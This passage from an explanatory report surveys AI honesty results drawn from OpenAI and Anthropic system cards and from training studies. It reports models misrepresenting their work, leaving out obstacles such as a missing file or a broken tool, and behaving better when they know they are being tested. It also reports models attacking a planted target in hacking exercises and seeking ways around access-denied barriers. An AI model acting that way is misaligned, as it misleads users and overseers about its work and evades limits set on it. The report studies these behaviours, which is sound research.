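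OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. The gap was widest when the models did little reasoning, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The test somewhat favours new models, however, because the conversations were chosen for an older model's errors, and a new model that was no more accurate overall would probably make errors in somewhat different places.

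*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. On ECLeKTic, a test with questions in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was unsure on 55.2% of the questions and wrong on 12.1%, which leaves about 33% right. The summary calls the model well calibrated. These figures don't quite establish that, but when the model did give an answer on ECLeKTic, it was right roughly three quarters of the time.

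### Models' accounts of their own work

An AI agent that writes code or searches the web also has to report what it did. It doesn't need to recall anything from pretraining to do this, because the relevant facts are in the text it has just processed. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model is given a task that would normally need a search tool, but the tool is broken. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the broken tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, such as claiming to have run a check that never happened, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

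The next release partly reversed this improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

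If someone asks an agent to total the sales in twelve monthly files and the March file is missing, the agent might add up the other eleven and write, "I have added up the sales files. The total is $48,200." Both sentences may be true, but the user will assume the total covers the whole year. A test of factual recall would not detect this omission, so a model could improve on AA-Omniscience while its reports got worse.

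The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can often identify the obstacle but leave it out anyway. The marketplace chatbots also stopped reliably passing on information they had once training rewarded customer satisfaction. OpenAI hasn't shown that a reward caused the omissions in GPT-6.2, but it considers such deception a plausible sign that a model prioritises finishing the task.

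Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argues that tests will tend to become more misleading as this continues, so a new model that only matches the old one's scores may be worse. That inference is speculative, but it is a good reason not to assume that a low rate of deception in tests will hold in ordinary use.

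### How far trained behaviour spreads

If post-training gave a model truth as a general aim, the model should also be honest in tasks it was never trained on. The best recent evidence about how far trained behaviour spreads concerns general conduct rather than factual statements. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

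OpenAI also reports that training against cheating carried over in part to new situations. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the software that ran the exercise, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in other tasks during training but had not built practice versions of this one. In another test, which OpenAI wrote after Astra's training had ended, the model met a barrier such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

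In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. They found that training on examples of the desired behaviour can produce little improvement beyond the test those examples resemble. Training on the reasons for good behaviour generalized further, in one set of experiments with older models.

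The obvious way to train for factuality is to reward right answers and abstentions on short questions. This could raise scores on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, which consist of short questions, without making the model more careful in a long biography or more likely to mention that a file is missing. Training on the reasons for honesty might help in those cases, but Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, so their results don't establish that it would.
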